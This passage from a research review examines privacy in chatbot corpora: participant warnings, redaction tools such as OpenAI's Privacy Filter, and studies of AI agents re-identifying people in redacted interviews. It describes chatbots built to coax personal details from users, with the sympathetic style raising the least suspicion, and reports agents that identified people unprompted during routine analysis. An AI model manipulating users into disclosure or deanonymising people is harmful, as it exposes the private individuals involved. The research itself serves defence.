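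Chang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each participant's conversations along with the GDPR's definition of personal data. It flagged three of 823 participants. Two were false alarms because the participants had rephrased a maths problem about a man's date of birth in the first person, and GPT-4o treated the birthday as theirs. The third appeared to have shared personal details, so the researchers removed that person's conversations.

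One person in 823 is very few compared with the 22% of turns in which Karnam and colleagues found personal data in donated histories. But Chang and colleagues expected few disclosures because of the task. Someone asking which number does not round to 500 has no reason to mention an employer. Chang's team did not read the conversations of people GPT-4o had not flagged, so the true number may be higher, though the task makes a large number unlikely.

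Community Alignment's design also steered people towards impersonal subjects. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* reports that 19,981 of the dataset's 26,521 English conversations began with a ready-made opening message, such as a request for popular cafés in an Indian city.

The red-teaming task instead brought personal information into the conversations, including addresses, phone numbers, and passport and social security numbers. Participants typed some of these details and the models produced others. Ganguli and colleagues found 916 attacks that tried to make the model reveal personal information. A warning about sharing one's own details does not cover a request for somebody else's address. The researchers checked some of the addresses and found that the model had made them up. They still removed everything that matched their search patterns, and warned that some personal information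 might remain.

The user-simulator study could have been a better test, because people who write with an AI assistant have more reason to mention their own lives. The paper describes a careful check, including a hand review of some messages that the scan had passed. But it does not report how many messages needed redaction, so readers cannot tell whether participants followed the instruction.

None of the four studies in the table compared people who saw an instruction with similar people who did not, which a researcher could do by assigning participants at random. If 20% of people would normally disclose something and the instruction halved that share, about 200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ChatBench's rate of one in 823, the same test would need nearly 40,000 people per group. A useful trial therefore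 needs a task that naturally leads people to talk about themselves. It could compare two wordings, so that everyone gets a warning, or give half the participants a name-replacing tool like Serenari and Lee's.

### How the chatbot's questions affect disclosure

One randomised experiment shows that the design of a conversation can greatly change how much people disclose, though it varied the chatbot's behaviour rather than the instructions. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, analysed the conversations of 502 people, each of whom talked to one of 12 chatbots. The researchers had built these by combining three language models with four conversational styles:

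- The benign chatbot used the model's default settings and had no instructions to seek personal information.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information throughout the conversation.
- The user-benefit chatbot answered the participant's request first and then asked for personal information.
- The reciprocal chatbot also answered first, but added sympathy, reassurance and short stories about other people's experiences.

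Participants knew the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot but learned its full purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data. The researchers used a language model to count disclosures in 103 categories. Its counts agreed closely with those of a researcher who coded 60 of the conversations by hand.

Most people disclosed almost no personal information to the benign chatbot. The direct and user-benefit chatbots obtained the most, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot obtained less than those two, but significantly more than the benign one. More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the three inquisitive chatbots disclosed something, compared with 24% when the researchers requested similar information through an optional web form.

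The paper's abstract calls the reciprocal approach the most effective, which is true only if effectiveness includes not arousing suspicion. Participants considered the reciprocal chatbot less of a privacy risk than the direct and user-benefit ones, and trusted it about as much as the benign one. The three inquisitive chatbots asked for personal data at similar rates, so the differences between them probably come from how they asked.

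People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. Most of these are quasi-identifiers, which the instructions in the studies above hardly cover. People disclosed health conditions and income less often, perhaps because they recognised them as private or because the chatbots asked about them less.

Some participants lied to protect themselves. Zhan and colleagues checked a sample of answers against demographic details Prolific already held, and confirmed that 40 people had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbot, four to the reciprocal one and three to the benign one. Intrusive questions may therefore produce a corpus that contains more personal details, but also more false ones.

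Researchers who ask participants to withhold personal details should also check what their chatbot asks for. Otherwise, the chatbot may ask a participant a friendly question about her job soon after she has read that she should not mention it. Researchers can tell the chatbot not to ask such questions, and can read some test conversations before recruiting anyone. The experiment did not test whether participants who had read a warning would resist the questions.

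### Warnings in commercial services

Companies can also warn users in a privacy policy, but people can usually accept the policy without reading it, whereas a study can require participants to go through a page containing the instruction before they begin. Participants are also paid to complete a task that the researchers chose, so they lose little by leaving out a personal detail. Someone who asks a commercial chatbot about a contract or an illness may get a worse answer if they leave out such details.

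In 2025, contract workers reported seeing users' real names and contact details in Meta's chatbot logs, so at least some users share such information. Meta says it places limits on reviewers, but these apply only after a user has typed the details. A chatbot that adapts to its users also gives them a reason to type more.

The contractors' accounts do not show whether those users had read a warning, so they do not establish that warnings fail. But many of the ChatGPT users Tran and colleagues surveyed had discussed subjects such as their health even though they considered chatbot conversations sensitive. A warning that only tells people about the risk may therefore change little. A reminder that appears when someone pastes in a long document, and offers to replace the names, would come at a more useful moment.

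### What an instruction cannot prevent

Participants can leave out only what they recognise as identifying. A name is easy to recognise, but a job title becomes identifying only in a particular place. Marta would have to consider how few people in Aldermere share her job, or her mix of past employer and politics. Roller and colleagues found that even annotators with written guidelines struggle to mark such details consistently, and participants with a chatbot task to finish are unlikely to do better. They may also not know what else a reader could find out, such as whether their employer lists its staff online.

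Some tasks require personal details. A chatbot can translate a cover letter that names an invented employer, but to advise someone on her real career it needs to know roughly what she has done. Medical advice may depend on age, medication and earlier illnesses. The user-simulator study's instruction would have ruled out the conversations needed to learn how people use chatbots for health questions. PRISM could have asked participants to leave out their employers and towns, but not their views on religion or abortion.

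In studies like these, researchers can still ask people to leave out whatever the task does not require. A question about a drug's side effects needs the patient's age and other medicines, but not the name of the clinic. The instructions could include an example like this for each task, so that participants do not have to work out for themselves which details are needed. Researchers should also tell participants that the conversation itself may identify them, which PRISM's consent form did not do.

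## Redacting conversations

Instructions to participants cannot help with conversations that have already been written, such as donated histories and company logs, and even participants who read the instructions overlook identifying details. Whoever holds the corpus then has to find the personal details and remove or disguise them. Software does most of this work, because people cannot closely read a million conversations, but how much it finds varies greatly with the text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free redaction model from April 2026, caught 98% of the personal text on one benchmark and 49% of the personal details on another.

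### Three ways to find personal details

Pattern matching is the fastest method. Software searches the text for every item that has a given form. An email address, for example, is a run of characters, an "@" sign, another run of characters, a dot and an ending. In Marta Ellison's conversation, the software would find her email address in both the English letter and the German translation, because the form is the same in any language. It would find nothing else, because names, jobs and employers have no fixed form.

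A detector can also mistake harmless numbers for personal information. A string of ten digits may be a phone number, an order number or the answer to a sum. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) describe a detector they built at Cisco that is meant to report an ambiguous string as a bank account number only if the surrounding text mentions something like banking or payments.

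To find personal details, a trained classifier predicts a label for each word from the words around it. It learns to do this from texts in which someone has marked such details. In "my former manager, Peter Lund, will gladly give you a reference", the phrase before the name suggests a person even if "Lund" never appeared in the training texts. A classifier can also learn to flag jobs, employers and towns, but only if the training texts mark them.

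Many tools combine the two methods. Microsoft's Presidio, which *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes as the current standard in companies, uses patterns for items with a fixed form and a classifier for names. In Marta's conversation, it should find her email address, the two people's names, and perhaps the town.

The third option is a language model with written instructions. In *Redact or Keep?* (2026), researchers gave models a whole tutoring dialogue and had them return a list of passages that ordinary software can then delete. The models in *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) instead reproduced the text with the personal details masked, and the researchers tried them in a bot that censored messages on the chat service Discord. A list is easier to check because the rest of the text stays the same, while a model that reproduces the text may also change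 or drop words unrelated to privacy.

However, rewriting can make a detail vaguer instead of removing it, which neither of the other methods can do. A model could change "water-quality officer in Aldermere" to "a technical job in a small town", which still shows researchers what kind of work Marta does without directly identifying her.

The most capable language models usually run on another company's computers, so using one for redaction means sending that company the text that needs protection. *SurrogateShield* raises this objection to Amazon's and Google's redaction services. *Redact or Keep?* ran three of its four models on local hardware and used Google's Gemini only for comparison, under a formal data-use agreement.

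### Deleting, labelling or replacing

Once the software has found a detail, it can delete the detail or replace it with a label or an invented substitute. The table shows all three methods on one clause of Marta's letter.

| Method | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | "my former manager, will gladly give you a reference" | Broken sentences; readers cannot tell what is missing |
| Labelling | "my former manager, PERSON-2, will gladly give you a reference" | Unnatural text; any name the tool missed stands out |
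| Replacing | "my former manager, Daniel Hurst, will gladly give you a reference" | False facts that readers may take for real ones |

Deletion does the most damage to a dialogue. If the software removes every name, a reader cannot tell whether a later "he" is Peter Lund or Marta's father. Numbered labels avoid this as long as PERSON-2 means the same man in every message and in both languages. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) builds this consistency into all four designs it compares. Labels are enough for many kinds of research, such as counting how often people ask for translations. *Redakto* (2026) tested meaningful labels and random masks on various tasks and found that redacted text could remain useful.

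Labels are less suitable than invented values for training a chatbot, because real users do not write "Dear PERSON-4", and a model trained on many such messages may start to produce the labels itself. Invented values keep the text natural and give some protection when the redaction tool misses a real name, because a reader cannot easily tell that name from the invented ones, whereas it would be obvious among labels.

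Good substitutes are harder to produce than labels. *SurrogateShield* criticises Presidio because the values it generates may be the wrong type and may not stay unique across sessions. A substitute should also fit the rest of the conversation. Replacing Aldermere with London would change what a reader concludes about Marta's life. An invented phone number may also belong to a real person. Researchers who replace details should tell users of the corpus which kinds of facts they invented, since a study of where people live would otherwise count fictional towns.

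Wrong redactions also make a corpus less useful, whichever method follows. In maths lessons, for example, redaction software can mistake the numbers in an exercise for personal details. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) used a language model to review the redactions a data provider had already made in tutoring transcripts and sort them into personal, not personal and uncertain. The model also looked for personal details the provider had missed, and wrote plausible substitutes for the genuine ones. Three researchers then checked its work.

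### How Privacy Filter labels text

The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a classifier for redacting text. OpenAI first trained the classifier as a language model to predict the next word, then replaced its output layer and trained it to label words. It can use the text on both sides of a word, and it labels a whole document in one pass. Anyone can download it, and it is small enough to run on a laptop, so the text need not leave the user's computer.

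The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a score for each of 33 labels. One label, "background", means the token is not personal information. Each of the other 32 combines one of eight categories of personal information with one of four positions. The token can be the beginning of an item, the inside, the end, or the whole item. If the name "Peter Lund" is split into the tokens "Peter" and "Lund", the correct labels are "beginning of a person" and "end of a person".

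Choosing the best label for each token separately could produce nonsense, such as the end of a name that never began. The software therefore scores whole sequences of labels:

> total score = start term + sum of the token scores + sum of the transition terms + end term

The software adds a transition score for each pair of neighbouring labels and rules out impossible pairs. The standard Viterbi algorithm then finds the valid sequence with the highest total score without trying every combination.

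Users can adjust the results through six numbers that change the transition terms. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Aldermere" scores 2.0 as background and 1.5 as an address, so by default the software leaves the town's name in the text. If the user adds 0.7 to every transition into a personal item, the address score rises to 2.2 and the software removes the name. The same change makes the software remove other borderline words too, so recall rises and precision tends to fall.

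Whether it is better to redact too much or too little depends on how the data will be used. *ASIRF* (2026), which tests language-model agents against Privacy Filter, treats a missed detail as a severe failure and an unnecessary redaction as a mild one. That weighting is sensible for a corpus that anyone will be able to download, but less clearly right for medical conversations that a few researchers will study under supervision, since the model might remove dates and places that the research needs.

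### The eight categories and Marta's letter

| Category | What it covers | In Marta's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Names and usernames of private people | Marta Ellison, Peter Lund |
| Email | Personal email addresses | Marta's address |
| Address | Specific places linked to a private person | Possibly Aldermere |
| Date | Dates of birth and other identifying dates | Probably none |
| Phone | Private people's phone numbers | None |
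| Web address | Private links and IP addresses | None |
| Account number | Bank, card and other account numbers | None |
| Secret | Passwords and access keys | None |

Three of the twelve details from the first section fit a category. The town is borderline because OpenAI defines an address as a "specific location" but counted city names as addresses when it scored the model on its main benchmark. "Six years" and "a year" are lengths of time rather than dates.

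The other eight details fall outside the scheme: Marta's job, her time in it, Corvan Dairy, her year away from work, the Green Party, the post she wants, her request for a German version and her father's stroke. Privacy Filter could follow OpenAI's definitions perfectly and still leave all eight in the text. OpenAI says it designed the model to prioritise personal identifiers and often to keep context that does not point strongly to one person. Users cannot add a category in the settings, but they can fine-tune the model on examples that mark jobs or employers.

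### OpenAI's own tests

The main benchmark, PII-Masking-300k, consists of artificial texts in six European languages. OpenAI reported a precision of 94.04% and a recall of 98.04% when it announced the model. It then corrected the benchmark, because the model had flagged many details that the benchmark's makers had apparently missed. A second AI model classified about 10,000 of these flags as correct, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 that they checked. Once these flags no longer counted as false alarms, precision rose to 96.8%, and recall barely changed.

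OpenAI also tried to correct errors where the benchmark marked a detail that the model missed, but abandoned this because the second model agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time. The corrections therefore remove apparent false alarms but not apparent misses, which is a reasonable choice for a privacy tool.

The 98% refers to tokens rather than complete details. The model card's per-language results, which appear to count complete details, show recall of 94% to 97%, or about 96% overall. Some of the difference comes from details the model caught only in part. Missing a comma may be harmless, but masking "Marta" and leaving "Ellison" is not.

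OpenAI's stress tests produced much lower figures. One of them varied the position of a clue, such as the words "my home landline number". With the clue just before the detail, the model found 86% of the personal text. With the clue just after it, recall was 71%, and with no clue it was 58%. Dates depended on clues the most, with recall falling from 89% with the clue in front to 22% without it. For phone numbers it fell from 92% to 32%. Addresses were hard in every version, and the model never found more than 41% of them. (Elsewhere, the model card gives a recall of 96% for what seem to be the same English examples with the clue in front, and does not explain the difference.)

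Unusual formats also caused misses. Recall was 63% for details with extra spaces and 67% for numbers spelled out in words, but 98% for email and web addresses with "dot" written out. OpenAI made up all these examples to be difficult, so the figures don't show how often the model fails on ordinary text. But people do write like this in chats, sometimes to keep software from recognising an address.

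OpenAI warns that the model may miss uncommon names, regional naming customs and initials, and may remove the names of public figures and places. The company recommends human review for medical, legal, financial and similar text, and says the model does not guarantee anonymity.

### Results on other kinds of text

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) independently evaluates the model on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. It counts a detail as found only if the model marks exactly the right stretch of text, which is stricter than counting tokens. The table shows the English benchmarks that concern personal information.

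| Kind of text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General artificial text (AI4Privacy) | 86% | 85% |
| General artificial text (Nemotron-PII) | 46% | 70% |
| Customer support | 46% | 84% |
| Medical questions | 32% | 82% |
| Legal questions | 31% | 81% |
| Financial documents | 64% | 49% |

In financial documents, the model recognised formatted items such as account numbers but missed details in running text, including employers' names. Corvan Dairy is the same kind of detail. Across the benchmarks, email addresses and phone numbers were the easiest to find and people's names the hardest.

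Privacy Filter's precision on medical and legal questions is low partly because the benchmark marks only details about the person asking. The filter also flags other people's names, and the benchmark counts these as mistakes. Flagging those names would be correct for a conversational corpus, since Peter Lund needs protection as much as Marta does.

Uppala also tested the model on names in general and encyclopedic text, where it did far worse, finding almost none in Ukrainian and Persian. OpenAI's tests measured recall of 89% for Russian and 86% for Arabic. The two results are hard to compare because encyclopedias mostly name public figures, whom Privacy Filter is supposed to leave alone. Anyone with a corpus in these languages should test the model on some of their own conversations before relying on either result.

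Presidio scored below Privacy Filter on all six benchmarks in the table. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, did better than Privacy Filter on the medical, legal and financial texts and worse on the other three. It found 95% of the details in the medical questions, compared with Privacy Filter's 82%. Newer general-purpose models would probably do better still, but they cost more to run over a large corpus.

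The lowest recall figures come from Tonic.ai, a company that sells a competing redaction tool. Its *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026) used more than 500 real documents and reports a recall of 10% on web pages and 38% on health records. Real documents are a better test than artificial ones, but Tonic chose the documents and had an interest in the result. One of its example misses is the address of a company's orders department, which Privacy Filter should ignore because it belongs to no private person. If many of the other misses were like this, the 10% figure is a poor measure of how well Privacy Filter detects private individuals' information. Some of Tonic's other examples are fair, such as a missed postal address and a missed phone number that followed the words "Fax No.".

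Tonic also tried changing the model's numeric settings. On four short examples, the most aggressive settings found 14 of 15 details but produced five times as many flags, including the words "our" and "please". Adjusting the settings will therefore not always make the model work well on unfamiliar text.

Fine-tuning worked better in several tests. Training OpenAI's model on a tenth of the available medical and legal questions raised its recall on them from 79.5% to 96%. Uppala found that a different model overtook the unmodified Privacy Filter on general and financial text after training on about 500 labelled examples. Someone with a large corpus could therefore label several hundred of their own conversations, train on some and measure recall on the rest.

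The quality of the labels limits the reliability of all these scores. Hsu and Berlin examined a later benchmark from the makers of PII-Masking-300k and found many doubtful labels. For example, the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" is labeled a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, between 59% and 86% of the details marked in either the original labels or a second set were marked only in the original, mostly because the text gave too little evidence for the category. Hsu and Berlin's comparison is also not a neutral test of which tool is best, because one of the detectors is their own, and that detector does not look for names.

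People also disagree about what to redact. *RedactionBench* (2026) compared models with human volunteers on 48 realistic documents. The best kind of model scored 0.81 on the benchmark's own measure, and the volunteers scored 0.77. Checking by hand is still worthwhile, but two people should do it independently and discuss the cases where they disagree.

### Why dialogue is harder than documents

Roller and colleagues created DialogPII because most earlier work on redaction concerned medical records and similar documents. In conversation, people use informal language, leave sentences unfinished, refer back to earlier remarks and disclose things spontaneously. DialogPII contains 147 artificial dialogues in each of 11 languages, including emergency calls, therapy sessions and insurance enquiries. A language model wrote them, and people then edited them and marked 19 kinds of personal detail.

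Privacy Filter has no category for 3,890 (39%) of the 10,038 details that annotators marked in the English part of the dialogues. These details are organisations, professions, relationships, products and quantities. The dialogues are artificial, so the proportion in real chats may be different.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the dialogues and tested it on ten real phone calls between friends or relatives. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 95% in English and 94% in German on unseen artificial dialogues, but fell to about 85% and 86% on the real calls. These scores ignore whether the classifier chose the right category, which matters little for redaction. Ten calls are a small sample, but the drop suggests that results on artificial dialogues are too optimistic.

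Chatbot users type their messages, so speech recognition errors are not a problem for redaction tools, but the tools still have to connect one message with another. For example, a chatbot may ask for a phone number, and the user may reply with only the digits. A tool that processes each message separately misses the question, which is the kind of clue Privacy Filter relies on heavily. The question is also lost if researchers discard the chatbot's messages before redacting the user's, so it is safer to run the tool on the whole conversation and discard the chatbot's messages afterwards.

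Even then, the model may miss a personal detail if the clue to it is too far away. In another OpenAI stress test, a user said that "marigold" would stand for an account number, then gave the number much later. The model found fewer of these details as the gap grew.

### How many conversations keep an identifier

Even a tool with 98% recall can leave identifiers in more than 2% of conversations, because a conversation is clean only if the tool finds every identifier in it. Suppose a corpus has 8,000 conversations with personal information, about as many as Mollaeefar and colleagues' model flagged, and each contains five identifiers. If the tool finds each identifier independently with probability 0.98, it finds all five with probability 0.98⁵, or 0.904. The other 9.6% of conversations, about 770, keep at least one identifier.

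The table repeats the calculation for lower recalls.

| Recall | Where the figure comes from | Identifiers missed, of 40,000 | Conversations with at least one left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | OpenAI's main benchmark, by token | 800 | About 770 |
| 96% | The same benchmark, apparently by complete detail | 1,600 | About 1,480 |
| 79.5% | OpenAI's test on medical and legal questions | 8,200 | About 5,460 |
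| 49% | Uppala's test on financial documents | 20,400 | About 7,770 |

At a recall of 79.5%, more than two-thirds of the conversations still contain an identifier. To leave an identifier in fewer than 80 of the 8,000 conversations, the tool would need a recall of about 99.8%. The calculation covers only identifiers that the benchmark marks, so Marta's conversation could count as clean even if it still included her job and former employer.

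In practice, misses within a conversation are correlated. A tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it each time it appears. A user who spells out numbers in words does so throughout, and if someone writes in a language the tool handles badly, it may miss personal information in every message. In OpenAI's tests on artificial text, recall was 93% for Portuguese but 80% for Hausa.

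When misses cluster, fewer conversations are affected, but more identifiers remain in each. In the extreme case, the 800 identifiers missed at 98% recall would all fall in 160 conversations, each of which would keep all five of its identifiers. If misses were independent, a conversation would almost never keep all five. Misses may also affect the same users repeatedly, so a high average recall can hide a group of people whose names the tool hardly ever removes.

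If Marta's name appears four times and the tool removes three, its recall on her name is 75%, but anyone can still read the name. Software can prevent much of this by removing every copy of a name once it has found one, including the copy in the German reply, but this does not help if it misses the name everywhere. A hand check should therefore include extra conversations in less common languages and unusual formats as well as a random sample.

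### Project Lily

In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents and real prompts, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, but they may see whole conversations. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

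According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI uses a Privacy Filter model for this step. The company said in April that it uses a fine-tuned version internally, so the public model's scores may not apply. The contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes reveals earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. Such a summary can combine quasi-identifiers from many conversations, and the public version of Privacy Filter would leave most of these identifiers in place.

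Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer before publication, but later pointed to a help page. OpenAI states on its page *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services* that a limited number of staff and outside service providers may access conversations to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. The company says it logs this access, and it asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review.

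Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a larger group. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are, because outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. The complaint concerns what OpenAI told its users, so better redaction would not settle it.

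Neither Cox's report nor OpenAI's account states how often personal details reach the contractors. But a filter limited to the public version's eight categories would let through details such as Marta's job and former employer even if it made no mistakes.

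## Testing whether redacted conversations still identify people

A redaction tool can score high recall on a benchmark and still leave text that identifies its writer. A more direct check is to try to re-identify people in a corpus before releasing it. In 2026 several research teams tried re-identification with AI agents, which are language models that can search the web and work through a task in many steps. The agents linked some redacted interviews to real people, in one study for less than a dollar each.

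### How ordinary details combine

Suppose a corpus gives each writer's region, age band, sex, religion and occupation, much like the survey answers published with PRISM, and one writer is a Buddhist midwife aged 35 to 44 in a region with a million adults.

| Detail | Share of adults | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the region | | 1,000,000 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 16% | 160,000 |
| Woman | 50% | 80,000 |
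| Buddhist | 0.5% | 400 |
| Midwife | 0.1% | 0.4 |

Each detail alone fits at least 1,000 people in the region, but the expected number who fit all of them is 0.4. If matches are scattered at random, the chance that nobody else fits them all is e^−0.4, or about 67%.

Multiplying the shares wrongly assumes that these details are independent. Nearly all midwives are women, so her sex adds almost nothing once a reader knows her job. Few midwives are retired, so the 35 to 44 age band might include 25% of them. Of the 1,000 midwives, 990 would be women, 248 of those would be in the age band, and 1.2 of those would be Buddhist. That is three times the first estimate, and it lowers the chance that nobody else fits to 29%. Multiplying the shares can also overestimate the number of matches, for example if Buddhists in the region rarely became midwives. Published census tables that combine several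 characteristics are therefore safer to use than separate percentages.

In the best-known result of this kind, Sweeney found that postal code, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population (cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The full date of birth contributes most to identification. Eighty years of birthdays and two genders give 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations, more than the number of people in most US postal codes.

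Even when a combination of details is unique to one person, a reader needs another source, such as a staff directory or personal acquaintance, to connect it to a name.

### Why re-identification has become cheaper

Film ratings published by Netflix and search histories published by AOL in the 2000s showed that records without names can identify people. Identifying people from these datasets took expertise and patient manual work. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated both attacks in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, using AI agents that had only general instructions.

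In the Netflix test, the agents received a few of a person's ratings, with some scores and dates slightly wrong, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous histories. With two films, GPT-5 chose correctly 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original specialised method. With eight films, both models were right at least 97% of the time.

The researchers chose 40 AOL search histories, out of about 1.6 million, in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up. An agent with web access named ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. This 25% success rate doesn't apply to AOL users in general, because the 40 histories were not a random sample.

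Agents can also identify people without being asked. When asked for ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 constructed test cases. A researcher who gives an agent a corpus for a harmless purpose may therefore get a participant's name back.

Lermen and colleagues showed that free text can also identify people. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. In a larger test, the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts and found 45% of the right accounts, with 99% of their guesses correct. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

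Lermen and colleagues warn that these success rates may overstate how often other users could be identified, because people who link their accounts in public presumably take less care to stay anonymous. They also found that people were easier to match when there was more text to compare. When they matched people across film forums, with 90% of guesses correct, they found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A donated history of several hundred chats gives a reader far more to compare than a single conversation does.

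### The Anthropic Interviewer dataset

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted. An AI tool called Anthropic Interviewer had asked 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs how they use AI at work.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested whether the scientists' interviews still identified them. A language model picked out the 24 interviews in which the scientist mentioned a publication. An agent then searched the web for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in every candidate. For seven interviews, it gave a candidate its highest rating. Li compared these transcripts with the publications by hand and accepted six of the matches. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li named nobody and withheld the details that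 would make the attack easy to repeat.

The six matched interviews are 25% of those Li attacked, but about 5% of the scientists. A match to a publication doesn't always identify one person, because a paper may have several authors, though some of the matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which has only one. No participant confirmed a match.

Research projects are unusually good quasi-identifiers because few people work on the same narrow problem, and those who do publish under their own names. The interviewer began by asking each scientist to describe a recent project from initial idea to final output, and its follow-up questions brought out more detail. Removing names afterwards could not make these descriptions anonymous. The transcripts also included scientists' doubts about their own skills, criticism of colleagues, and uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid.

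Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested that it hide the dataset at least temporarily, inform the participants and ask for their consent again. According to Li, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic then clarified the consent in the dataset's description, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

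Anthropic's reply is persuasive if participants understood that strangers would read the raw text, because their consent then did not depend on the redaction. But Li points out that the full consent process is not public, and that the interviewer assured the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Some participants could reasonably have understood this as a promise of anonymity. The advice also relied on participants recognising which details would identify them, and a scientist can hardly answer a question about a recent project without giving such details.

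Three later studies tried to identify people from the same transcripts. Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 33 scientists who had discussed past research. The agent made 11 identifications, and the researchers accepted nine after checking them by hand. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, May 2026) and *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, October 2026) both covered all 1,250 interviews.

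| Study | Interviews attacked | Matches accepted | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 | Comparison with the publication by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | Comparison by hand |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | Expert review of the evidence |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | Same person in at least three of four runs |

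The repeated runs in the October study removed many false leads. A first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 pointed to Anthropic's dataset itself and three to a business. The 53 matches in the May study include cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as one paper's co-authors. The two studies suggest that agents could identify about 3% to 4% of the participants, though nobody knows how many of these matches are right. Tianshi Li worked on three of the four studies, so they are not fully independent. However, Lermen's team reached a similar result for the scientists.

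### Rewriting the transcripts that gave people away

In the May study, Li and colleagues tested whether rewriting the 53 transcripts could protect people without making the interviews useless. They rewrote each transcript with several methods, then gave the rewritten versions to three AI agents with web search.

The researchers' own method, AURA, begins with eight standard attributes, such as age, location and occupation. A model with web access then adds whatever else might identify this speaker, such as an unusual combination of tools. A language model rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer these attributes, which shows where the risky passages are. AURA then returns to the original transcript, drafts several replacements for only those passages, and chooses the version that leaks least. If two leak equally little, it keeps the more useful one.

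To measure usefulness, the researchers listed facts about each speaker and findings a social scientist might draw from the interview. They combined these into 4,758 pairs, such as a speaker's profession and a reason for distrusting AI, and had another model judge how many it could still recover.

| Method | Re-identified, of 53 (range over three agents) | Combinations still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
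| Presidio, which masks names and similar items | 26–40 | 96% |
| One request to a language model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One request to a language model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Earlier anonymiser by Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes only | 8–14 | 73% |
| AURA, with attributes added for each speaker | 2–7 | 76% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

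In the AURA rows, Presidio preserved nearly everything a researcher would want, but the agents still identified between 49% and 75% of the speakers. The detailed instructions, which asked the model to preserve opinions, experiences and the structure of the dialogue, protected people less well than the brief instructions. At its strongest setting, random word replacement with a mathematical privacy guarantee stopped every attack but destroyed the content.

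AURA's advantage seems to come mainly from looking for details specific to each speaker. With the eight standard attributes alone, it protected people about as well as the earlier anonymiser. The gap between seven and 12 identifications under the strongest agent could be due to chance, but AURA with added attributes did better under all three agents. It still lost about a quarter of the combinations. Human readers judged 87% of the rewritten passages they compared to be faithful to the original, so the rewritten passages are unreliable for studying small differences in wording.

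These success rates also cover only transcripts that agents had already identified once, so they do not apply to the whole corpus. Agents search differently each time, so they might have failed to identify some of the 53 speakers in a second attack even without rewriting.

### Interviews with known answers

Nobody can score an attack on the real interviews exactly, because Anthropic has not published who the participants were. Wen and Li therefore built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 invented interviews about real people whose identities they knew. These people had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where members invite questions, and had linked to public pages about themselves. A language model wrote the interviews from those pages, leaving out direct identifiers or only hinting at them, and reviewers redacted any that remained. Human judges could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's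 real ones.

The researchers tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. This is far above the rate for the real interviews, partly because half of the people were journalists, filmmakers, company founders or professors. Wen and Li warn against treating the figure as an estimate for the general population. It is more useful for comparing attackers and defences.

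An attacker who can't check the answers can still discard most wrong guesses by keeping only those the model marks as high-confidence. For the six strongest configurations, 18% to 45% of all named candidates were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the high-confidence ones. Even without web access, three models that anyone can download named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned about them in training.

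To compare defences, the researchers took 143 interviews that at least one of 12 configurations had identified, and ran the attacks again.

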